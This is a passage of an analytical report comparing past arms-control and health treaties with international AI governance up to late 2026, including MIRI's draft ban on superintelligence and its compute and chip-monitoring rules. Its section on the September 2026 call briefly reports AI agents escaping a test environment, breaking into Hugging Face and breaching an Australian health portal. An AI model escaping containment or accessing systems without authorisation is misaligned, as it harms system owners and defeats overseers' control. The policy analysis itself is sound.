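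The convention also restricts trade with countries that have not joined. The United States had insisted on these sanctions under Presidents Reagan and Bush, but by 1997 they threatened its own exporters, because the treaty was due to take effect on 29 April whether or not the Senate had approved it. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, warned that staying out could cost American chemical companies hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. Webber said the same in a letter quoted in *Business backs the CWC*, a collection of statements on the Federation of American Scientists' website. The sanctions therefore gave American companies a reason to lobby for ratification.

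Opponents questioned the industry's motives. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the association hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran. Webber angrily rejected that accusation at the hearing. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the hearing, objected that the association spoke for 191 companies while the treaty would affect at least 3,000. Biden put the number affected at about 2,000 and said nine-tenths of them would only have to fill in a short form. A separate association of mostly small chemical makers also supported the treaty, according to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*.

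Helms made a better point when he quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who argued that large companies cope easily with regulation and that this keeps smaller rivals out of the market. A leading company may therefore support a rule because it burdens competitors more, whether or not the rule improves safety.

The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. Industry support weakened the claim that the treaty would ruin American business, and this probably mattered because the margin was so small. Other things also influenced the vote, including President Clinton's written promise to the Senate Republican leader that the United States would withdraw if the treaty undermined controls on chemical exports.

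The companies' work on the inspection rules may have mattered more than their lobbying, because governments could not easily have learned from anyone else which checks were practical in a working plant. The treaty's members have since destroyed all the chemical weapons they declared, and the United States finished in 2023. Compliance is still incomplete. International investigators found that Syria used sarin in 2017, four years after it joined, and a 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

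### The failed protocol on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol under which states would declare relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations.

American drug and biotechnology associations had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, as FAS records, but that treaty exempted plants that make organic chemicals through biological processes. The new protocol would have covered them. The drug companies' association opposed routine visits and wanted inspections only after a specific accusation. It was worried about trade secrets, since a valuable production strain can be grown from a few cells and a stolen sample could let a competitor make the same product. Britain and several other countries held practice visits and reported that inspectors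 could do useful work without learning trade secrets, but the American industry remained opposed.

In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other members that the United States could not accept the draft even if they amended it. He said the draft would endanger national security and confidential business information and do little to deter cheating. The other governments did not go ahead without the United States, and the negotiations collapsed before the end of the year.

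Mahley's statement shows that the industry's argument had reached the government, but the government also had strong objections of its own. A small laboratory can grow dangerous bacteria with ordinary equipment and clean up quickly, so inspectors might have found little. The United States also had secret biodefence projects to protect. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the government had built a small germ factory to test how easily terrorists could build one, and that it planned to engineer a more potent form of anthrax for defensive research. The Bush administration had also rejected the Kyoto Protocol earlier that year, so it had little interest in new treaties.

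Chemical companies had started with similar fears about their secrets, but their government wanted a treaty and worked with them for years to make inspections tolerable. In the biological weapons talks, the industry and much of the American government were sceptical for different reasons, and neither had much reason to persuade the other. A more helpful drug industry would have removed one objection to the protocol, but not the military objections.

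### The tobacco convention

Governments adopted the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003 against the wishes of most cigarette companies. It requires members to mandate large health warnings on packets and to ban or restrict advertising. Article 5.3 requires them to protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests, and guidelines adopted in 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary and to do so openly.

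The rule grew out of experience with tobacco companies. In 2000 a committee of experts used internal company documents to show that the companies had tried for years to undermine the World Health Organization's work. In 2001, during the treaty talks, Philip Morris, British American Tobacco and Japan Tobacco published voluntary standards for their marketing. Hadii Mamudu, Ross Hammond and Stanton Glantz later found in company documents that the companies had intended the standards as an alternative to the treaty.

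More than 180 parties, including China, have joined the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. The United States signed it in 2004 but never ratified it. Governments did not need the tobacco industry's support to adopt the convention, but its purpose was to reduce smoking, and adoption alone does not show that it has.

Steven Hoffman and colleagues tested the convention's effect on smoking in a 2019 study in the medical journal *BMJ*. They used data from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries, which accounted for more than 95 per cent of the world's cigarette consumption. They checked whether the trend in cigarettes smoked per adult changed after 2003. They also used the earlier data to forecast consumption without the treaty and compared the forecast with actual consumption. Neither method showed a significant change in the global rate of decline. The result was the same when they replaced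 2003 with 1999, when negotiations began, or with the year the treaty became binding on each country.

The global figure combines opposite regional results. In high-income and European countries, adults smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than forecast. In low- and middle-income and Asian countries, they smoked over 500 more. One possible explanation is that companies responded to stricter rules in rich countries by selling harder elsewhere. Another is that rich countries were already tightening their laws and would have continued without a treaty. Nearly every country joined within a few years, so the study had no good comparison group of non-members.

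The individual measures do seem to work. In 2017 Shannon Gravely and colleagues compared 126 countries and found that each additional major tobacco measure a country fully adopted was associated with a fall in smoking of about 1.6 percentage points. The problem may therefore be that countries join the treaty without adopting strong measures, since the convention has no penalty for members that do little. A rule that keeps an industry away from government also cannot do much where the government owns the industry, as in China. The Chinese state monopoly makes more than 40 per cent of the world's cigarettes, and the agency that runs it also helped to carry out the convention.

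Excluding an industry is also easier when officials don't need its knowledge. Independent doctors had established that cigarettes cause cancer long before the 2003 tobacco treaty, and anyone can measure the warning on a packet. AI companies know much more than outsiders about how they trained their unreleased models and what those models can do. Shutting the companies out of an AI treaty's technical work might protect governments from lobbying, but governments would lose much of the information they need.

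### When companies accept rules, and how frontier AI compares

Four conditions help to explain why chemical companies supported two treaties while drug and tobacco companies resisted the others.

| Condition | Ozone treaty | Chemical weapons ban | Biological weapons protocol | Tobacco convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies could keep making money | Yes, from costlier substitutes | Yes, with few sales lost | Yes, if their secrets were safe | Only by selling fewer cigarettes than they wanted |
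| Rivals faced equal burdens | Largely | Largely, among members | In principle | Varied by country |
| Outsiders paid a penalty | Trade bans | Trade bans | Nothing comparable | None |
| Companies trusted the protection of their secrets | Yes, through patents and voluntary licensing | Yes, after years of trials | No | Not a central issue |

Whether frontier AI has a substitute depends on the rule. If a treaty required safety tests before release, a company could sell much the same model a few weeks later. A limit on capability is harder for companies to accept, because capability is what customers pay for. Researchers might one day find ways to build systems that are just as useful and much safer, and Dugoua's results suggest that a binding rule could speed up the search. But AI researchers lack the kind of list that chemists had in 1987, when they already knew which molecules to try.

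Frontier AI does not yet meet the condition of equal burdens. A rule that bound only American developers would put them in the position DuPont was in when its European rivals went on selling CFCs for spray cans. The best Chinese models are only months behind, so an American company restricted for even a year could lose its lead. American developers may therefore support a strict limit only if China takes part, in which case the companies and the major powers are not separate obstacles.

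Members of an AI treaty could penalise countries that refused to join, but only incompletely. A few companies and states control essential stages of chip production, so members could in principle deny chips to those countries. Members of the CFC treaty could also stop the forbidden product at the border, but anyone can download an open-weight model. Since members of an AI treaty could not reliably keep such a model out, they would have to penalise its developer or the developer's government.

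AI most resembles biotechnology in its need to protect secrets. Anyone who copies the file containing a model's weights has the product, much as a few cells can carry a production strain. AI inspections could follow the pattern of plant-by-plant agreements and managed access, and inspectors who check chips and electricity use may not need to see the weights at all. But the chemical industry took about two decades to reach rules it trusted, and AI companies would have to do so much faster.

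Maxwell and Briscoe add that companies in the same industry rarely stand to lose equally, so governments can look for the ones that would gain from a rule. A developer with unusually good safeguards might welcome a standard that its rivals would struggle to meet. DuPont's example suggests that one such company can be enough to end an industry's united opposition, but only if it is large and expects something worse if it refuses. DuPont weighed the treaty against stricter American regulation, and in 1997 American chemical exporters weighed ratification against sanctions. The American government is best placed to make such a threat to American AI developers.

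## What AI forums and talks have produced so far

The American government has signed some joint statements, helped found a network of testing institutes and opened talks with China, but it has not yet used its power over AI developers to support an international limit. The main arrangements since 2023 differ sharply in who takes part and what members agreed to do.

| Arrangement | United States | China | What members took on |
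|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Signed | Signed | Cooperation on understanding risks |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Signed | Outside | Legal duties on human rights, after ratification |
| Network of AI safety institutes (2024) | Founding member | Outside | Joint tests and shared methods |
| Paris statement (2025) | Refused | Signed | General principles |
| UN scientific panel (2025) | Voted against its membership | Voted for it | A yearly report |
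| New Delhi declaration (February 2026) | Signed | Signed | Voluntary projects |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | Outside | Outside | Support for tests, incident reports and a possible new body |
| US–China dialogue (September 2026) | Member | Member | Talks and a planned incident channel |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Outside | Outside | A common framework for evaluating models |
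| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | Leads | Outside | Cooperation on secure supply chains |

### Declarations that both powers signed

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, intentional or not. They agreed to study the risks together, but the declaration did not require anyone to change a law or delay a model. On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, which did not include China, discussed with leading companies how governments might test models before release.

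The summit's scientific work has lasted longer than its diplomacy. Governments commissioned a team led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to review the evidence, and the review is now called the International AI Safety Report. About a hundred experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025, and both the United States and China nominated advisers. *Time* reported that the United States declined to back the second edition in February 2026. The report was still published, so the joint review has so far continued despite a partial American withdrawal.

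At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they would work out thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks without adequate safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit nine months later. The United States signed, but China did not. Governments did not agree on any thresholds in Paris and still have not.

The summit series had become the AI Impact Summit by the time India hosted it in New Delhi in February 2026, and the hosts put access and economic development ahead of catastrophic risk. More than eighty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration, which consists of general aims and voluntary projects. The same American administration had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier. Neither text was binding, so legal obligation cannot explain the difference. The Indian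 hosts probably left Washington less to object to. It is therefore possible to get both major powers to sign, but the statements they have signed since 2023 have required almost nothing of them.

### Arrangements that the United States opposed

The Paris summit of February 2025 was the first at which a major power openly refused to sign the joint statement. tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*, a Lithuanian news report, counts 61 signatory countries, among them China, France, Germany and India. Other reports from that week gave 58 or 60, probably because the list was still growing and some reporters included the European Union and the African Union. The signatories said AI should be open, inclusive, transparent, ethical and safe.

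The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's statement for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President J. D. Vance criticised excessive regulation in his speech at the summit. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and didn't cover national security adequately. A more substantive statement might have won Britain's support, but it would have given the United States more to object to.

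In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to civilian uses of AI. The panel reviews evidence and may not prescribe policy. After each dialogue, the co-chairs write a summary. The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The EU's opening statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), called it the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members.

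American objections grew as the plan became concrete. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. When the General Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries were in favour and only the United States and Paraguay were against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. President Trump still held this position in November, when, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI in general.)

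The objections did not stop the panel, which includes two American scientists serving in a personal capacity. According to Elbalad News (2026), an Egyptian site, the panel had published its first brief on a single theme by late September, and Secretary-General António Guterres invited outside experts to contribute, including staff from frontier laboratories and safety institutes. American opposition is a more serious problem for the Global Dialogue. Scientists can write a useful chapter without their government's approval, but diplomats cannot agree on rules for American developers while the American government rejects the forum.

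China, by contrast, has supported the UN panel and dialogue. That support is easy to give because neither can restrain a Chinese developer.

### Groups of like-minded states

Smaller groups have done more technical work. Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU, launched a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Government specialists in the network develop common ways of testing models. One institute can make little use of another's score if the two ran the test differently. Before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open-weight model from Meta to see how much differences in method changed the results.

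The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and now calls itself an international network for the measurement, evaluation and science of advanced AI. It can't require a company to hand over a model. China is not a member, so the British and American institutes had no Chinese government institute as a network partner when they assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI has more legal force but covers a different subject. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, but states are not bound until they ratify. Parties must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. They may exempt activities that protect national security, and they can choose whether to apply the convention's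 duties directly to private companies or address them in another way. A country could comply with the convention and still allow a company to release a model that helps people make biological weapons.

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, discussed frontier AI at its summit in Evian, France, in June 2026. Days earlier, an American order had barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's models, so access was an immediate problem for the other governments. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that the leaders promised closer coordination and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access to American models for cyber defence. The other members wanted access but could offer Washington little in return except their custom, and President Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might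 cut it off at any moment.

The American government has been more willing to cooperate on supply chains. On 15 November 2026 it announced the San Francisco Declaration with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All ten countries take part in Pax Silica. According to VOA (2026), the members will cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and protect the ports, power systems and computer networks that the industry needs. The declaration also covers economic coercion and practices that distort markets.

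The reported terms don't require developers to test models or report accidents. The declaration could still matter for safety, because states that can track chips and stop smuggling would find it easier to enforce a limit if they ever agreed on one. For now, they are building these controls to compete with China. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said China opposed exclusive groupings and dividing countries along ideological lines.

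Britain, Japan and India joined this declaration less than two months after staying out of a much broader appeal for safety rules.

### The call for control of frontier AI

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched that appeal on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered at the United Nations in New York. The Finnish version, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission; Finland's president and prime minister both signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the number of countries had risen to 21 when the Dutch government published the text a day later.

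The signatories come from several continents and include Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. But the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

The leaders were reacting to events, citing AI systems that had got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained Singapore's signature by saying that such risks cross borders.

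They made three demands. Companies should adopt open safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region can get expert help and evaluations they trust. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore a new institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

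The leaders addressed the first demand to companies, but testing is mandatory only if some government can punish a company that skips it. Among the signatories, the European Commission comes closest to having that power over frontier developers, because EU law already requires the makers of the most capable models to evaluate them. The other signatories could pass similar laws for models sold in their markets, but they did not promise to.

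The third demand is vaguer still. As the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, the statement creates no agency, defines no thresholds and sets up no global testing regime. Governments had promised in Seoul more than two years earlier to work on thresholds, and until these are defined, an institution cannot convene states when a model crosses one. The nuclear comparison also has limits. The two strongest nuclear powers both wanted other countries inspected when the atomic agency's inspectors began checking compliance with the NPT, but neither of today's major powers has endorsed the proposed AI body.

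Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate and that companies can carry on in the meantime, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He says the EU and the American government could instead act now by enforcing European AI law and existing laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. His point about time is strong when American developers lead by only months. But his remedy depends partly on the American government, and Trump had promised two days before the launch not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

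### What followed the call

The most direct follow-up to the September appeal came from France, which had not signed it. On 9 November Macron brought together about fifty political leaders, executives and researchers, some in Paris and others by video. Six governments signed the resulting Paris Call, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026): France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The other five had already signed the September appeal. Ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also signed the Paris Call. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part but did not sign, and China did not sign either.

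The Paris Call is more specific than the September text. In the version the Élysée published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the evaluators will focus on cyberattacks, on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control, and will draw on the work of the network of institutes. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Governments also plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale harm, including across borders.

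Even a small public repository would be useful, because several signatory governments have few testers of their own and could use it to compare models without repeating every test. The incident provisions are weaker. The signatories agreed to strengthen early warning, but they agreed only to study whether to create an international mechanism for it.

Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no penalties. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the declaration lacks enforcement power. The declaration also contains no shared limits on risk, so a developer could sign it, publish an alarming test result in the agreed format and still release the model.

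Britain and Japan joined the Paris discussion but were not among the six governments that signed. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but said states could take different approaches to overseeing models. That could be a reason to avoid a common framework, although she did not present it as one. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement when his country holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. In November he said he would put AI at the forefront of the presidency and offered the expertise of the UK AI Security Institute.

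One clear advantage of the G20 is that it includes all six prominent countries missing from the September call. But it works by consensus, so the United States or China could block a demanding text as easily as either could at the nuclear talks described earlier. Burnham's negotiators may have to choose between a weak text that everyone accepts and a stronger one that some members refuse to join. Judging by the New Delhi summit, the weak text is more likely.

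Britain and Norway have meanwhile taken a much smaller step. On 12 November their ministers signed a statement of intent under which the UK institute and its Norwegian counterpart will share what they know about testing and about the risks of advanced models. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also mentions linking the two countries' international initiatives, but it creates no legal rights or obligations. It may give Norway's testers better methods without American or Chinese consent, but it gives neither government power over a developer.

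### The channel between Washington and Beijing

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on China's access to technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not meet again in that format before Biden left office.

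The United States and China reached their clearest agreement in Lima in November 2024, six months after their talks in Geneva, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their written accounts, so both clearly accepted it. The United States had already adopted this policy in 2022, so the main gain was China's public agreement. Neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision, and the agreement gave them no way to check each other's compliance.

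Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. AI became a formal part of U.S.-China relations at the Washington summit in late September. The two governments would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and create a channel for communicating about incidents, according to a White House fact sheet described in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The fact sheet did not define which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

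The American and Chinese accounts differ even on the name of the dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. Both governments confirm that they agreed to talk, but the change of name seems to come mainly from the American side.

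In a November speech, Bessent said the United States and China were setting up a direct line for prompt warnings about serious incidents and expected to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report. But in mid-November, on the eve of the Shenzhen summit, VOA reported that people briefed on the preparations had told Reuters the line was not yet working and that communication had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

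A telephone line between the two governments would be easier to set up than the reporting arrangements it would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. He suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Other experts expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic damage, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

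A channel between two governments for sharing incident reports depends on domestic rules for companies. Suppose, hypothetically, that American developers report about half of all serious incidents to their government, which passes half of those on to China. China would learn of about one incident in four, and a faster line would not change that share. If a domestic law raised the companies' reporting rate to 90 per cent, China would learn of 45 per cent of incidents, even if American officials still passed on only half of the reports they received.

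Each government also has reasons to keep quiet. A warning about an escaped system could reveal what a secret model can do, or which weakness it used to get out. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if the two sides can protect such information. The channel would not necessarily help other countries. Australia says that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there, but a channel between the US and China gives Australia no right to a warning. This may help explain why Australia signed the September call, which demands shared incident reports.

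Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most that the United States and China can achieve given their current relationship. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so both expect to gain by competing. Realists make a similar argument. McGuire still thinks talks have some use in helping the two governments understand the risks and build confidence, which is the institutionalist argument about the value of information.

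### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, says he counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements.

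If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But the evidence for it is much weaker. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general remark by Xi, reported by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The remark is consistent with Bessent's account but does not mention military decisions.

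Trump's own remarks were less specific. According to the Czech iDNES.cz report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, he said that he and Xi both saw value in at least minimal safeguards. Asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions. Vladimir Putin, who joined the two for part of the day, said only that all three leaders broadly agreed to pay attention to certain security threats from AI.

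How much the understanding would restrain anyone depends on the definitions it lacks. A commander who spends an hour checking a computer's list of targets is involved in the decision, but so is one who approves the list in a few seconds because the computer recommended it. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned that without clear limits commanders could come to rely on the machine under wartime pressure. Other states could not easily observe how carefully a commander had checked the list, whereas port inspectors could check the oil tanks in Ronald Mitchell's research.

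Neither the United States nor China has shown much interest in putting such limits in writing with other countries. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles, but the United States and China declined.

The talks have not slowed the competition either. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users can rent in foreign data centres. Bessent argued that the military understanding would survive this rivalry, and said in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He may be right that the understanding can survive, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on ways to avoid accidental war while they were building more missiles. Those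 agreements did not remove the missiles, however.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They also have to decide on tariff cuts and a trade truce there, which will leave less time for AI. A working incident channel with a published threshold, or an identically worded statement on military AI from both governments, would be a real advance on what they had produced by the end of November.

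## Proposals for a binding agreement with and without the United States and China

No arrangement made since 2023 limits how powerful an AI system a company may build. Two groups of researchers have drafted agreements that would, and both aim to stop anyone in the world from building superintelligence. One would put the United States and China in charge, while the other would have middle powers start without them and press them to join later.

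### A ban led by the two powers

The more detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation in Berkeley, California, that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles with a commentary on each. The agreement would ban the creation of superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. Scher and his colleagues think even a chance of extinction of around 10 per cent would justify a halt, and they say many experts give that figure. They also admit that the United States would lose its lead and that the halt would hurt industry and financial markets.

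The draft limits AI development mainly by counting the operations used in training.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Inspectors must approve and may monitor it |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 | Banned |

The ban applies to training compute above one hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. On Epoch AI's estimate, training GPT-5 took about 66 times the permitted maximum. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, because weights that are already public can't be recalled, but they couldn't train them much further. Earlier treaties have also set caps below existing levels. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers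 to scrap dozens of large warships.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They instead cap the number of operations used in training and leave a wide margin. A fixed cap weakens over time because better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If that continued, a run of 10^24 operations could produce a model as capable as GPT-5 in a little under four years, when the operations needed would have fallen by a factor of about 65 (3^3.8).

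The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose models, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading a training run across many small sites. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would stay legal. Scher and his co-authors concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but without this restriction their cap would only postpone the systems they fear.

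### Finding the chips and checking how people use them

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. It would also have to submit a register of those clusters, with the location, type and number of chips, and update it every 90 days. Anyone moving AI chips would need to give two weeks' notice and get permission. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many.

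The number 16 follows from the limits on training. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 chips would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore carry out a run that needs approval, but would need a long time to complete a banned one. Ten such clusters working together could finish a banned run in about ten weeks, so the draft treats linked clusters as one and restricts research on distributed training.

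Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Governments would have to find the smaller clusters themselves, using sales records, compulsory reporting and police investigations. This works only if the government wants to find them. An accurate Chinese register would also have to include smuggled chips, so Beijing would be admitting to breaches of American export law.

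Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to establish what the chips are being used for. The draft provides for on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun some of the declared work to see whether they get the same result. With 2025 methods, training a model requires far more data exchange between chips than using it to answer questions. Slowing the connections between chips could therefore prevent large training runs while still allowing a data centre to serve customers. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were being used for, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

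Devices built into the chips might eventually replace most of the inspectors. Scher and his co-authors rely on an estimate that robust versions would take two to five years to develop, and by late 2025 they had seen little progress.

Checking that nobody is using an existing model for dangerous work is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one. The draft mostly avoids this problem because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. Models have improved considerably since then, so an agreement negotiated now would probably require closer monitoring of their use, which would expose more commercial and personal information to inspectors.

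Rules on research are the hardest to verify. The leading developers employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. But a few people looking for a new approach to AI on ordinary computers would leave little evidence. The rules on chips are likely to work better because inspectors can see chips, just as they could see the oil tanks in Mitchell's research.

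### Who decides, and who faces force

An executive council would run the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, which could add others. The council would decide everything by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the technical body that applies the rules from day to day. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten a limit immediately, but only for thirty days unless the council agreed to keep the change. The council could also amend the agreement without a vote by the agreement's other members, who could only make recommendations.

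Scher and colleagues say this structure reflects where power over AI lies. It also weakens enforcement, because the text makes no exception to the consensus rule for a council member under suspicion. Any member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours of the council's approval. As written, however, the agreement would let China or the United States block an inspection on its own territory. The same rule would apply when the council decides whether a member has broken the agreement. The Baruch Plan would have removed the veto in such cases, and the Soviet Union refused it.

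The United States and China would therefore each depend heavily on their own intelligence services to watch the other. The draft makes this easier by forbidding members to interfere with satellites and similar means of observation, and by giving both countries everything the technical body learns. If one caught the other cheating, however, its main options would be to withdraw, impose sanctions or use force.

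States outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members could add sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the draft permits sabotage of computer systems, seizure of chips and military strikes to stop a superintelligence project, and members would promise not to retaliate if such an action was proportionate. Scher and his co-authors cite the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Both were attacks by strong states on a much weaker one, so they are poor evidence of what would happen if the suspect were the United States or China.

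### Whether partial adoption is enough

The agreement could make matters worse if careful countries stop developing AI while reckless ones continue. MIRI acknowledges this risk but argues that the agreement could work without every country joining, provided its members control the supply of chips.

The argument depends on supply-chain chokepoints, stages of production where a few firms or states have enough control to deny the product to everyone else. According to MIRI, American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron dominate production of the fast memory that AI chips need.

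A country cut off from these suppliers would have to rely on the chips it already had, which wear out and become obsolete. It could not evade the ban by renting chips in member countries, because inspectors would monitor those too. Members would also forbid their citizens to work on banned research abroad. Countries that joined would get access to supervised computing power, and poorer ones would get help paying for monitoring.

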